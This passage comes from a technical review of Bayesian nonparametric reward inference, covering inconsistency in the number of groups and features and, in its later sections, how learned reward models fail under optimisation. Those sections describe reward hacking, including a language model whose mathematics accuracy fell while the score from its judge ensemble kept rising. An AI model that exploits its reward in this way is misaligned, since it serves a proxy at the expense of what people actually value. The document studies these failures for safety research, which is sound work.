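The likelihood does not rule these arrangements out. Suppose everyone chooses A over B with probability 0.9, while reward functions drawn from the base distribution give A a probability of 0.5 on average. Moving someone who chose A into a new group multiplies the likelihood by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Moving someone who chose B multiplies it by 0.5/0.1, or 5. Averaged over people, the factor is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. One answer per person could not identify any groups, but the average is also 1 for longer records:

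Σ p(x) · m(x)/p(x) = Σ m(x) = 1

The sum is over all possible records x, where p(x) is the probability of x under the true reward function and m(x) is its average probability under the base distribution.

With enough data, the odds of one surplus single-member group against no surplus group are therefore about α. This alone keeps the probability of one group below 1/2 for α = 1 and below 1/6 for α = 5. Surplus groups of two add another α/2 to the odds, groups of three add α/3, and so on. The sum grows without limit, but slowly. For α = 1, the odds of a surplus group are 2.9 if it can have up to ten members and 7.5 if it can have up to 1,000.

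Miller and Harrison attribute the error to the sizes of the groups rather than to the growth of the prior count. For any given number of groups, the prior strongly favours arrangements in which some are tiny, so adding another tiny group lowers the prior probability only slightly. A posterior can therefore predict behaviour well and still get the number of groups wrong.

### Which reward models have this problem

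Miller and Harrison (2013) prove the general theorem in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*. It applies whenever each row of data is one of finitely many outcomes and the model gives every outcome some probability. Boltzmann-rational trajectories of fixed length on a finite grid meet this condition, and so do rankings of a fixed list. Choi and Kim's grouping model fixes α, so its posterior probability for the true number of reward functions cannot converge to 1. The corresponding probability goes to zero in the normal example, but the theorem does not establish this for Choi and Kim's model.

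How soon surplus groups appear depends on how much data each row contains. Suppose each person answers the same question 40 times, always choosing A with probability 0.9, and the base distribution treats every probability of choosing A as equally plausible. Putting someone with a typical record of 36 As in a new group multiplies the likelihood by only 0.12. The multiplier averages 1 across people, but 63% of that average comes from records with 25 As or fewer, which only three or four people in a million have. In a sample of a few hundred people, the odds of a surplus single-member group are therefore usually below 0.4α.

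This protection against surplus groups is stronger when trajectories are long and the reward function has many weights, because a random reward function rarely fits a long record well. This may be why the main ObjectWorld run found no surplus groups among its 20 trajectories, even with α = 5. The protection is much weaker when a mixture groups single actions instead of whole trajectories.

### Priors that let the number settle

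Capping the number of groups does not by itself solve the problem. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extends Miller and Harrison's theorem to a wider family of nonparametric priors and to finite versions of them. One finite version gives each of K possible groups the parameter α/K, and its posterior still fails to settle on the true number of groups when that number is below K. A language-model reward model with a cap of 20 groups and parameter 1/20, which behaves much like a Dirichlet process, therefore has the same flaw.

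Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that putting a prior on α removes the inconsistency in some cases. Miller and Harrison had conjectured that it could remain. When the data keep fitting a small number of groups, the posterior for α moves towards zero, which makes new groups less probable. The effect is slow, because the prior odds of one more group fall only in proportion to 1/log n.

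Miller and Harrison prefer a prior under which the number of groups is finite but unknown. It places a distribution over the number (1, 2, 3 and so on) and, given that number, a distribution over the groups' shares. If the groups are identifiable and the model of behaviour is correct, the posterior converges to the true number under very general conditions. The sampler is nearly the same as for a Dirichlet process. The Gnedin process that Santi and colleagues used for rankings is a prior of this kind.

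The table compares these choices when the true number of groups is one. It gives the odds of one extra single-member group against none, with the average likelihood factor set to its limit of 1.

| Prior | 100 rows | 10,000 rows | 1,000,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, α = 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 possible groups, parameter 1/20 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Dirichlet process, exponential prior on α with mean 1 | 0.18 | 0.095 | 0.066 |
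| Gnedin process, γ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |

Reward models fall outside the theorem by Ascolani and colleagues. Their main result requires non-overlapping components that are shifted copies of one shape, each confined to a bounded interval. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, every trajectory is possible under every reward function, so the components always overlap. The theorem also restricts the prior on α. For one example with uniform components, the proof covers an exponential prior only if its mean is at most 1/38. A uniform prior from zero to any fixed maximum also qualifies. The Gamma(1, 1) prior that Görür and colleagues used for features is exponential with mean 1, so it would not meet the exponential condition, but that condition is sufficient rather than necessary.

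A less demanding aim is to estimate how many groups have a substantial share of the population. Alamichel and colleagues show that an earlier theorem by Rousseau and Mengersen applies to the finite prior with parameter α/K. If that parameter is less than half the number of weights in each reward function, the total share of the surplus groups shrinks to zero. With six reward weights the threshold is 3, so a parameter of 1/20 is far below it. But the theorem requires a strong form of identifiability, so the modeller would first have to rule out any changes to the rewards that leave behaviour the same.

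### How large the error is in practice

Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, measured the error in the number of groups on simulated data. They drew two-dimensional points from four normal components with shares of 44%, 30%, 25% and 1%, and gave α an exponential prior with mean 1. With 500 points, the Dirichlet process mixture put some probability on more than four groups. With 10,000 points, it still tended to overestimate the number, and for some data sets the most probable number was above four. A prior on a finite number of components did better. The extra groups were small, and the overall grouping could be accurate even when the number was wrong.

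The method for turning the samples into one final grouping often mattered more than the prior. Chaumeny and colleagues minimised the variation of information, a distance between groupings based on how much knowing one reveals about the other, and got four groups in all 50 data sets of 10,000 points. On one of those data sets, a common method based on the adjusted Rand index gave 161 groups, because it created many small groups where the components overlapped. A paper that reports only the number of groups in its final grouping should therefore name the method that produced it.

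These tests favoured the models in one respect, because each point came from a component of the assumed shape. They also used points in a plane rather than behaviour, so they provide little evidence of how often a reward model would find surplus groups.

### Surplus features under the Indian buffet process

A similar calculation applies to features when the rows are people. The prior odds of adding a feature that only one particular person has are α/N, and any of the N people could have it. If the shared features are already well estimated, the likelihood factor again averages 1. This suggests odds of about α for one surplus feature, however many people take part.

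The calculation does not apply to Choi and Kim's feature construction or to Görür and colleagues' choice model, because more demonstrations or choices do not add rows in either.

Ohn (2022), in *The convergent Indian buffet process*, argues that the standard buffet process suits data with a finite number of features poorly, because its expected count keeps rising with the number of rows. His alternative first draws the total number of features K from a Poisson distribution with mean γ. Each feature then gets a popularity from a Beta(a, κ + 1) distribution, and each row has the feature with that probability. (Ohn writes a as α.) The expected number of features in use among N rows is

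E[K₊] = γ · (1 − Π (κ + j)/(a + κ + j))

where the product runs from j = 1 to N. With γ = 5, a = 1 and κ = 0, the expected number is 4.8 for 20 rows and just under 5 for 2,000. The standard process with α = 1 goes from 3.6 to 8.2.

Ohn tested both priors on a model with four true factors, using 50 observations of between 50 and 300 variables, with the variables as rows. The standard process overestimated the number of factors, and the error grew as variables were added, while the convergent process stayed close to four. But the comparison was uneven because, with Ohn's settings, the expected number of factors was about 18 for 50 variables and 34 for 300 under the standard process, and about one under the convergent process. A standard process with a lower expected count might have done much better. The paper's theorems describe the prior, so its evidence about the posterior comes from this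 simulation.

*Restricted Indian Buffet Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Williamson, 2015) describes a prior that lets the modeller choose any distribution for the number of features in each row, such as exactly three per person. This is useful when that number is known, but the prior isn't designed to stop the total number of features from growing.

### When the behaviour model is wrong

A prior on a finite number of components leads to the right number only if the components have the right shape. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that if the shape is wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number can go to zero. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the true distribution of the observations. If no finite mixture of the assumed components matches that distribution exactly, but larger mixtures come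 ever closer, every fixed number of components eventually fits too badly.

Cai and colleagues fitted normal components to data from two Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails. The inferred number of components rose as the data grew from 50 to 10,000 points. It also rose when 99% of the data came from two normal components and only 1% from a Laplace distribution. In data on gene activity in 3,008 mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types when given 100 of the cells, then kept finding more as cells were added. Setting an upper limit on the number of components doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the limit.

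The theorem covers finite mixtures with a prior on the number of components, and Cai and colleagues conjecture that Dirichlet process mixtures behave the same way. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives a similar warning about its own method.

For choices, the surplus of groups does not grow without limit. If each row is one of finitely many outcomes, a finite number of groups can reproduce anything that a larger mixture can. For example, when each person answers one question 40 times, 21 groups are enough to match any spread of probabilities across people. With trajectories, the limit is too high to offer practical protection.

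Differences in how reliably people choose are a likely source of surplus groups. Suppose 20 people share one reward function, and each compares 40 pairs of options whose rewards differ by 1. Half of them have β = 0.5 and choose the better option 62% of the time, and the other half have β = 2 and choose it 88% of the time. A model that fixes β at 1 can fit this difference only with two reward functions, one four times the size of the other. Splitting the people this way raises the log-likelihood by about 37. Under a Dirichlet process with α = 1, the log prior probability of the split is about 14 lower than that of a single group, and averaging over the new group's rewards subtracts a few more units. The model will therefore infer two groups with near certainty, although everyone has the same values. If reliability varies continuously, a larger sample will reveal finer differences and produce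 more groups.

Wrong assumptions about how experts plan can have the same effect. In the café and park example, two experts with the same reward for leaving the café usually take different routes because one is less patient. A model that assumes they share a discount factor infers that they have opposite preferences.

Missing features can make the inferred number of reward functions too high or too low. As in the earlier school example, a model with no feature for schools may attribute drivers' dislike of schools to a listed feature that is common nearby. If that feature is residential streets for some drivers and main roads for others, the model infers two reward functions when the drivers share one value. If instead half the drivers avoid schools, the other half don't care, and no listed feature is related to schools, the model infers one group and leaves the detours unexplained.

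### Merging groups and weakening the likelihood

Researchers usually ignore tiny groups when counting. Miller and Harrison call this a departure from the model and leave open whether it gives the right number as the amount of data grows without bound. Ignoring tiny groups also leaves small minorities out of the count, because size alone can't distinguish their groups from surplus ones.

Guha and colleagues' merge-truncate-merge algorithm has a stronger justification. It merges components with similar parameters, removes those with small shares and merges again. The number of components left converges to the true number if the behaviour model is correct. Alamichel and colleagues extended this guarantee to other priors. But running the algorithm requires knowing how fast the posterior approaches the true mixture. In their proof for the Pitman-Yor process, a relative of the Dirichlet process,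 that rate can be as slow as 1/√(log n). This value falls only from 0.33 at 10,000 observations to 0.27 at a million, so the algorithm could still merge groups that are quite different.

Merging components does not correct for a wrong likelihood. Chaumeny and colleagues refitted their four-component data with a model that could not represent correlation, although one component was correlated. The model used several components to fit that one, and the summary that had always given four groups now usually gave seven. The result was still usually seven with a prior on a finite number of components.

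For reward models, a better rule is to merge groups that imply the same values. Rescaling each reward function to the same length before comparing them would merge the two groups that differ only in reliability. Comparing predicted choices would keep those two groups separate, but would merge groups whose rewards differ only by shaping.

Coarsening deals with small errors in the likelihood more directly. It assumes only that the data are close to what the model predicts, not that they are exact draws from it. A common version raises the likelihood to the power c/(c + n), so that n rows never carry more weight than c rows would. Small mismatches then no longer add up to evidence for new groups. Alamichel and colleagues cite work by Miller and Dunson that used coarsening to infer the number of groups with normal components when the true components were skewed. But coarsening again weakens the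 evidence for minority groups. With c = 100 and 10,000 people, a group of 200 has the weight of only about two people.

When the modeller knows the likely error, it's better to change the behaviour model. Giving each person their own β removes the reason to split people by reliability, provided the modeller also fixes the scale of the rewards. A wrong discount factor needs its own correction, and a missing feature has to come from a designer, a person or another data source.

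### Testing an inferred number

Simulation can show how much the inferred number depends on the likelihood, although a modeller can't prove that the likelihood is right. The following checks suit a grouping model and, with small changes, a feature model.

1. **Simulate from the prior.** Draw groups, reward functions and behaviour for the real number of rows. The simulated number of groups shows what the model expects before it sees any data. The simulated behaviour shows whether the prior allows people as consistent, or as careless, as the real ones.

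2. **Vary α tenfold in each direction.** For 20 trajectories, α = 0.1, 1 and 10 give prior means of 1.3, 3.6 and 11.3 groups. Run several chains with different random seeds at each value, since the single seed in the ObjectWorld test made its results for α hard to interpret. If the posterior number follows the prior mean, the data contain little information about it.

3. **Refit data with a known number.** Simulate data sets from one, two and three of the fitted reward functions, with the same environments and the same amount of data per person. Use the same sampler and the same method of summarising the groups. If the model reports three groups for eight of 20 data sets that contain two, a result of three on the real data is weak evidence for a third.

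4. **Break the behaviour model on purpose.** Simulate people who share one reward function but whose β varies between 0.5 and 2, then fit the usual model with β fixed. Repeat this with a wrong discount factor and with one feature removed from the list. The resulting numbers show how many groups each error could create by itself.

5. **Fit growing subsets.** Cai and colleagues used nested subsets, each contained in the next, to show the number rising. Under a Dirichlet process, doubling a large number of rows adds about 0.7α expected groups before the model sees any data. A much faster rise suggests either a wrong likelihood or real groups that were too small to detect earlier.

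6. **Compare predictions on held-out choices.** Hold out some choices from every person, and compare the model with versions that have fewer groups. Include a version with one reward function and a separate β for each person. Surplus groups caused by a wrong likelihood can improve prediction, because they capture real differences in behaviour. Beating a single group with fixed β is therefore not enough to show that people have different values. If the version with personal β predicts just as well, differences in reliability are a sufficient explanation.

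## Testing whether the inferred model resists reward hacking

A reward model can pass every check in the last list and still fail when a machine optimises it. Held-out choices resemble the training data, but the highest-scoring outcomes an optimiser finds may not. The value dimensions that matter most here are reward features, because an optimiser can sacrifice anything the learned reward leaves out.

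### What leaving out a value can cost

A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) supports the case for inferring more features. In its setup, a person values L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a function C that also rises with each attribute must stay at or below zero. A machine receives a proxy reward that rises with J of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and it increases this reward step by step as far as it can.

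The theorem has two main conditions:

- For every utility level u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough. The lower u is, the further it must be able to fall.

Under these conditions, fully optimising the proxy pushes utility below u. The proof starts from the set of feasible states with utility of at least u. This set is closed and bounded, so one of its states has the highest proxy reward. From that state, the machine can lower an ignored attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. This raises the proxy reward above that of every state in the set, so the new state must have utility below u, as must any state the machine reaches by improving the proxy further.

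For example, suppose a robot's work has two attributes, speed a and care b. Utility is a + b, and the constraint is e^a + e^b ≤ 2. If the proxy counts only speed, the robot moves down this table:

| Speed | Highest possible care | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.62 | −1.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.73 | −1.13 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, then does harm. Care falls without limit as speed approaches its maximum of about 0.693, so the last, tiny gains in the proxy do the most damage.

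Adding the missing feature would prevent this even if its weight were badly wrong. A proxy of 10a + b overvalues speed tenfold, yet its optimum has a true utility of −1.1. In this example, omitting a feature lowers true utility far more than misjudging its weight does, which is a good reason to worry about a model with too few value dimensions.

The theorem applies whenever J is less than L, so it gives no credit for finding 99 attributes out of 100. Partial progress can still help when losses are bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares may add up to at most 100. If no attribute can go below zero, optimising the sum of J attributes ends at a utility of 10√J, which is 14.1 for two attributes and 17.3 for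 three. From a starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7), worth 16, a proxy with two attributes ends with a loss and one with three ends with a gain. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as a case of their theorem, but squares also grow when an attribute becomes negative, so utility can't fall below −20.)

An alternative to adding features is to have the machine keep every ignored attribute constant, in which case a suitable proxy matches true utility exactly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the person can also replace the proxy at regular intervals, including two attributes at a time is enough to reach the best state, provided that U is concave and C is convex. They acknowledge that holding a large, unknown set of attributes constant is hard.

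### A value that never varied in the data

Inferring the number of features can't reveal a value on which the data are silent. Suppose all the demonstrations come from rooms without vases, and let w be the weight on each broken vase. Every value of w predicts the same demonstrations, so

P(w | data) = P(w)

A sampler may include a vase feature in some of its samples, but only as often as it would under the prior. Similarly, in the ObjectWorld run with no blue objects in the grid, the weight on blue objects simply followed the prior.

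Now suppose the robot has to choose between two plans in a room with five vases. Each unit of speed is worth 1, and w has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| | Speed | Vases broken | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Plan B | 11 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

Plan B has the higher posterior mean, but plan A scores higher when one standard deviation is subtracted. With a normal prior, B is better with probability 58%, because the model assigns equal probability to people enjoying broken vases and disliking them. A prior mean of −0.5 would give A the higher posterior mean as well, but a designer would need to know already that people dislike broken vases to choose that value.

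Priors that favour few features keep the inferred count low, but they make this worse because they put more probability on unseen features not mattering. If w is exactly zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise has the distribution above, the standard deviation of plan B's reward is 5√p. At p = 10% this is 1.58, and the cautious rule still picks A. A modeller who expects four of 128 atoms to matter might set p to 4/128, or about 3%. The standard deviation is then 0.88, and even the cautious rule picks B. If vases aren't on the designer's list of atoms, the model includes no uncertainty about them, and both rules pick B.

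Posterior uncertainty about which group a user belongs to can also protect a value. Suppose a new user belongs with probability 0.9 to a group that doesn't care about vases, and with probability 0.1 to one that loses 1 for each broken vase. Plan B then has a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so an agent that maximizes the posterior mean picks B, while one that follows the cautious rule picks A.

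Values that always vary together cause a milder form of the problem. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated choices between language-model answers using a reward of one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data, then tested the reward models on similar answers and on answers where the correlation was negative.

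| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar answers (%) | Accuracy with negative correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

When two values are highly correlated, one feature can fit the data nearly as well as two. An inferred count of one would then look right until an optimiser produced answers in which the two values diverged, because accuracy on similar answers hardly reveals the error. This is a realistic problem, since the correlation in the full data set is 0.63.

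### Planning with the uncertainty

Neither of Choi and Kim's nonparametric models uses its uncertainty when choosing actions. In feature construction, they plan from the posterior mean because it minimises the squared error of the estimated reward, and their grouping model also averages rewards for a new trajectory. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes this practice as common in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and the *Bayesian robust* methods described below respond to it. Planning from the mean maximises expected reward, but *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that it ignores the uncertainty the posterior was meant to capture.

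Their own method treats a reward that a designer has written down as evidence about what the designer wants. If the true weights are w, the probability of the written reward w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β·w·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average total of each feature when a robot follows w̃ in the training environment. If that environment contains no lava, the written reward provides no evidence about the weight on lava. The robot therefore samples many weight vectors from the posterior and picks the path whose worst-case reward is highest.

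Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grids where a robot had to reach a target and stay off the grass. The training grid was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test grid was lava. The cautious robot avoided lava far more often than one that took the written reward literally. It also did so in a harder version, where it saw 50 raw numbers per square and had no built-in lava feature. Both robots did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The cautious one had to infer the weights from behaviour on terrain that the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to work out how uncertain the weights were.

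The reward hacking experiment used two sensors that agreed throughout training. In the test, one sensor classified lava as a target and the other classified it as grass. The literal robot went to lava squares if they were close, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. The list of features was fixed in all these experiments, so the protection came from uncertainty about their weights and from planning for the worst case.

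Cautious planning needs a reference point. Suppose the designer records intact vases instead of broken ones. Plan A then has a reward of 10 + 5v, where v is the weight on each intact vase, and plan B has a reward of 11. Only plan A's reward is now uncertain, so subtracting one standard deviation favours B, even though counting intact vases expresses the same preferences as counting broken ones. Measuring each plan's reward relative to that of the room's starting state, which has five intact vases, restores the right choice, plan A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results from the average features seen in training, but they expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

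A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) makes the degree of caution adjustable by maximising

λ · (expected reward) + (1 − λ) · (average reward in the worst cases)

If the worst cases are the worst 5% of the posterior, plan B averages 0.7 in them, so the robot picks A unless λ is above 0.90. One version of the method measures regret relative to the expert's demonstrations, which also provides a reference point. The original method uses linear programming, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* extends it to continuous states and actions.

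Asking people questions can remove the uncertainty. *Asking Smarter Questions* identifies features whose weights were learned poorly from demonstrations, gives those weights a flat prior, and asks people to compare trajectories that differ in those features. In simulations with a robot arm, this beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% with few questions. One comparison of plans A and B would reveal more about vases than any number of demonstrations in rooms without them. But the method also pushes a feature's weight towards zero if a language model labels the feature irrelevant, so a mistake by the language model can hide something people value.

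### What the nonparametric studies measured

Expected value difference is closer to a test of reward hacking than its name suggests, because it scores a policy that fully optimises the learned reward, which is the greatest possible optimisation pressure in that environment. In the ObjectWorld experiment on feature construction, Choi and Kim also used ten new grids for each training grid.

However, the supplied atoms covered everything in the true reward, and the new grids contained the same kinds of object, so there was no missing value for the optimiser to neglect. Testing at only one level of optimisation pressure also can't show whether true reward peaks early and then falls. Finally, the comparison models, FIRL and GPIRL, differ from the buffet process model in much more than how they set the number of features.

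The grouping experiments have similar limits. Choi and Kim report expected value difference and the quality of the grouping, but the EM method they compare against differs from theirs in both its inference and its limit on the number of groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that limit. The studies of choices and rankings measure prediction or grouping, and no machine optimises the learned rewards. None of these studies plots true reward against optimisation pressure.

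### A Bayesian reward model with 1,024 factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, come closer to such a test with a language model. For each answer, a neural network produces K activations θ, none of them negative. The reward is their weighted sum:

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

The weights Φ are also non-negative and are the same for all answers and all people. Activations and weights both have Gamma(1, 1) priors, and the model approximates their posterior by variational inference. This design is meant to make each answer activate only a few factors and to shrink the weights on misleading factors to zero. The model is Bayesian, but it does not infer the number of factors, K, which the designers fix at 1,024.

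The table gives accuracies in percent for reward models built on small Gemma language models. The ensemble averages three Bradley-Terry models, and InfoRM is meant to discard irrelevant information from the answers. RewardBench is a standard collection of preference tests.

| Test | Bradley-Terry | Ensemble | InfoRM | Non-negative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices, 40,000 training comparisons | 68.8 | 69.9 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
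| RewardBench, 40,000 training comparisons | 64.5 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| RewardBench, newer Gemma, 400,000 comparisons | 77.5 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 79.5 |

The new model clearly beats Bradley-Terry, but it only slightly leads InfoRM on RewardBench with the smaller data set and falls behind in the last row.

On a test where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward, a sign of length bias, fell from 0.488 with Bradley-Terry to 0.123 with the inferred model. But accuracy rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%. Guessing would score 50%, so the inferred model still usually gave the higher reward to the worse answer.

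Duan and colleagues also varied the optimisation pressure. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew N answers, let a reward model pick the best, and scored that answer with a larger "gold" reward model standing in for people's true preferences. N ranged from 1 to 405. A common measure of the pressure is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which describes how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. It rises from 0 to 5 over this range. On the newer Gemma model, answers picked by the non-negative model got the highest gold scores and those picked by Bradley-Terry the lowest. This is real evidence that the new model is harder to exploit. But the gold model learned from the same collection of preferences as the models under test, so it may share their biases towards length and style. The experiment also kept K at 1,024 and so provides no evidence about the number of value dimensions.

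In the last experiment, Duan and colleagues trained two language models, each with eight billion parameters, against the new reward model using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over eight benchmarks of skills such as mathematics and reading. However, their printed averages for the starting models do not match the individual scores, and recomputing them gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks, on trivia and reading comprehension, account for 94% of the first gain. For the second language model, four of the five rival methods have higher recomputed averages than the new method. These benchmarks also measure skills, and better skills do not show that a model has stopped exploiting its reward.

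### How much of the gain comes from sparsity

Duan and colleagues credit sparsity with removing misleading correlations, but none of their experiments isolates sparsity's effect. Compared with Bradley-Terry, their model adds a layer of factors, restricts them to nonnegative values, adds noise to the activations and shrinks the weights. In the small-model experiments, it also trained at five times the baselines' learning rate, which could by itself explain some of its faster learning. A fair test would compare the model with a version that allows dense, signed factors but has the same size, noise and learning rate.

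The prior may not be the main source of sparsity either. A Gamma(1, 1) distribution puts only 1% of its probability below 0.01. The training objective also multiplies the penalty for departing from the prior by 0.00001, whereas the usual objective would multiply the penalty on each answer's activations by 1. Exact zeros can come from the network, which replaces negative outputs with zero. Raising or lowering the multiplier reduced accuracy, but either change alters the noise and the shrinkage together.

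Another analysis compares rankings by the unweighted sum of activations with rankings by the full reward. The weights corrected a wrong ranking in 25.5% of test pairs. This shows the weights are useful, but the unweighted sum was not trained to rank answers, so it is a weak baseline for judging sparsity.

Inspecting the factors gives a mixed picture. Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to describe factors with large weights:

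| Factor | Description | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 343 | Poor replies, including needless refusals and harmful instructions | 0.0302 |
| 238 | Very short answers and refusals | 0.0293 |
| 491 | Step-by-step instructions with lists and headings | 0.0289 |

Two of the three factors describe style. The first factor mostly describes bad answers, but it still raises the reward because no factor in this model can lower it. For example, this factor responded strongly to a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Other factors may offset this effect, but a model that keeps such a factor has not separated values from biases.

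A nonparametric prior would not fix this. Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time when it is 100 words longer, because longer answers tend to be more complete. If completeness isn't available as a feature, the data support a length feature with a weight of 0.41 per 100 words. The model would then put the odds at about 3,300 to 1 that a rater would choose an answer padded with 2,000 useless words over the original. More data would raise the posterior probability that length belongs in the reward. Surplus features that fit noise cause a similar problem, because each one gives the optimiser another way to raise the score without improving the answer.

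### Ensembles and their shared errors

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Later work explains why the improvement stops.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' errors are unbiased, an ensemble of n models approaches the best achievable true reward at a rate of 1/√n. But models fine-tuned from the same base often make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove these. For instance, suppose each model's error has a shared part and an independent part, both with variance 0.5. The variance of the average error is

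0.5 + 0.5/n

Going from one model to five reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.77, and no number of models can bring it below 0.71.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows reward hacking under sustained optimisation. A language model learned to solve problems by maximising the average judgement of four models, including itself. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose, then fell, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Using several judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the hacking. The judges were not reward models trained on human preferences, but the experiment measured true success as optimisation continued, which the nonparametric studies did not do.

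Averaging an ensemble has the same weakness as planning from a posterior mean, because it ignores disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists alternatives that use it, including lower confidence bounds, which subtract a multiple of the uncertainty as in the vase example, and Bayesian dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network. These methods protect only as well as they estimate the uncertainty. If five reward models were trained on data without broken vases and all inherited a near-zero weight on vases from the same base model, their estimates would differ little, and subtracting their disagreement would still favour plan B.

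Ensembles can take less compute than several full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that put several output heads on one shared network, train a small add-on for each member, or average the members' parameters into one model. It cites a comparison in which separate add-ons protected better against reward hacking than separate heads did. A network with several heads may resemble the group models described earlier, but ensemble members differ because the data leave the reward uncertain, whereas groups differ because people do. Taking the lowest score across groups protects the group that likes an answer least, but not a value that every group's reward function omits.

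### Designing the missing test

A decisive test would vary only how the model sets the number of features. Simulated raters are the best starting point because their true reward is known. They might judge answers or trajectories by eight values, while a ninth attribute, such as length, correlates with those values in training but does not affect the true reward.

All the models should receive the same comparisons, candidate features, learning rate and compute. One model would infer the number of features with an Indian buffet process. Others would fix the number at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and another would start with 32 features and shrink their weights. The fixed number that represents ordinary practice should be selected by its fit to the validation choices, not by the true reward.

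One of the eight values would be wholly or partly withheld, in four different ways:

| Is the value in the feature list? | How it varies in the training data | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | In 2% of comparisons | Whether inference finds a value that a smaller model drops |
| Yes | Only together with another value | Whether the model stays uncertain about which one matters |
| Yes | Never | Whether uncertainty protects an unseen value |
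| No | Freely | Whether other features act as harmful substitutes |

The test environment must let the optimiser gain on other values by sacrificing the withheld one. The test would use each reward model twice, once with the posterior mean and once with a penalty for uncertainty, measured from the same reference point. Models with a fixed number of dimensions also need a posterior over their weights. Otherwise, the comparison could not separate the effect of inferring the number of dimensions from the effect of using uncertainty.

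The optimiser would then pick the best of N options according to each model, for N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. The optimisation pressure, measured by KL divergence, would be 0, 0.6, 1.8, 3.2 and 4.5. At each point, the experiment would record the learned reward, the true reward, the amount of the withheld value and the inferred number of features. A second run would use reinforcement learning to test stronger pressure, since picking from N options is unlikely to find outputs that the original policy rarely produces.

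The shape of the true-reward curve matters as much as its height. Suppose the true reward and the model's error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Picking the option with the highest learned reward out of 256 then raises true reward by an average of 2.0 standard deviations, compared with 2.8 for a perfect model. The learned reward overstates the gain, but true reward keeps rising as the number of options grows. A curve that turns downwards suggests a more serious fault, such as a withheld value that the optimiser increasingly sacrifices.

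The rare value in the first row is the test most favourable to nonparametric inference. If the buffet process model finds this value and keeps true reward high where the model with a fixed number of features chosen by validation fails, inferring the number has helped. But if a model with 32 features and shrinkage does equally well, the benefit comes from allowing enough features. For the value that never varies, every model should fail under the posterior-mean rule because the prior mean is zero, and only the uncertainty penalty should help.

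Each comparison needs repeated runs with new training data, in which the paired models share a data set and random seed. Detecting a mean difference of half the standard deviation of the paired differences takes about 32 pairs, with the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power.
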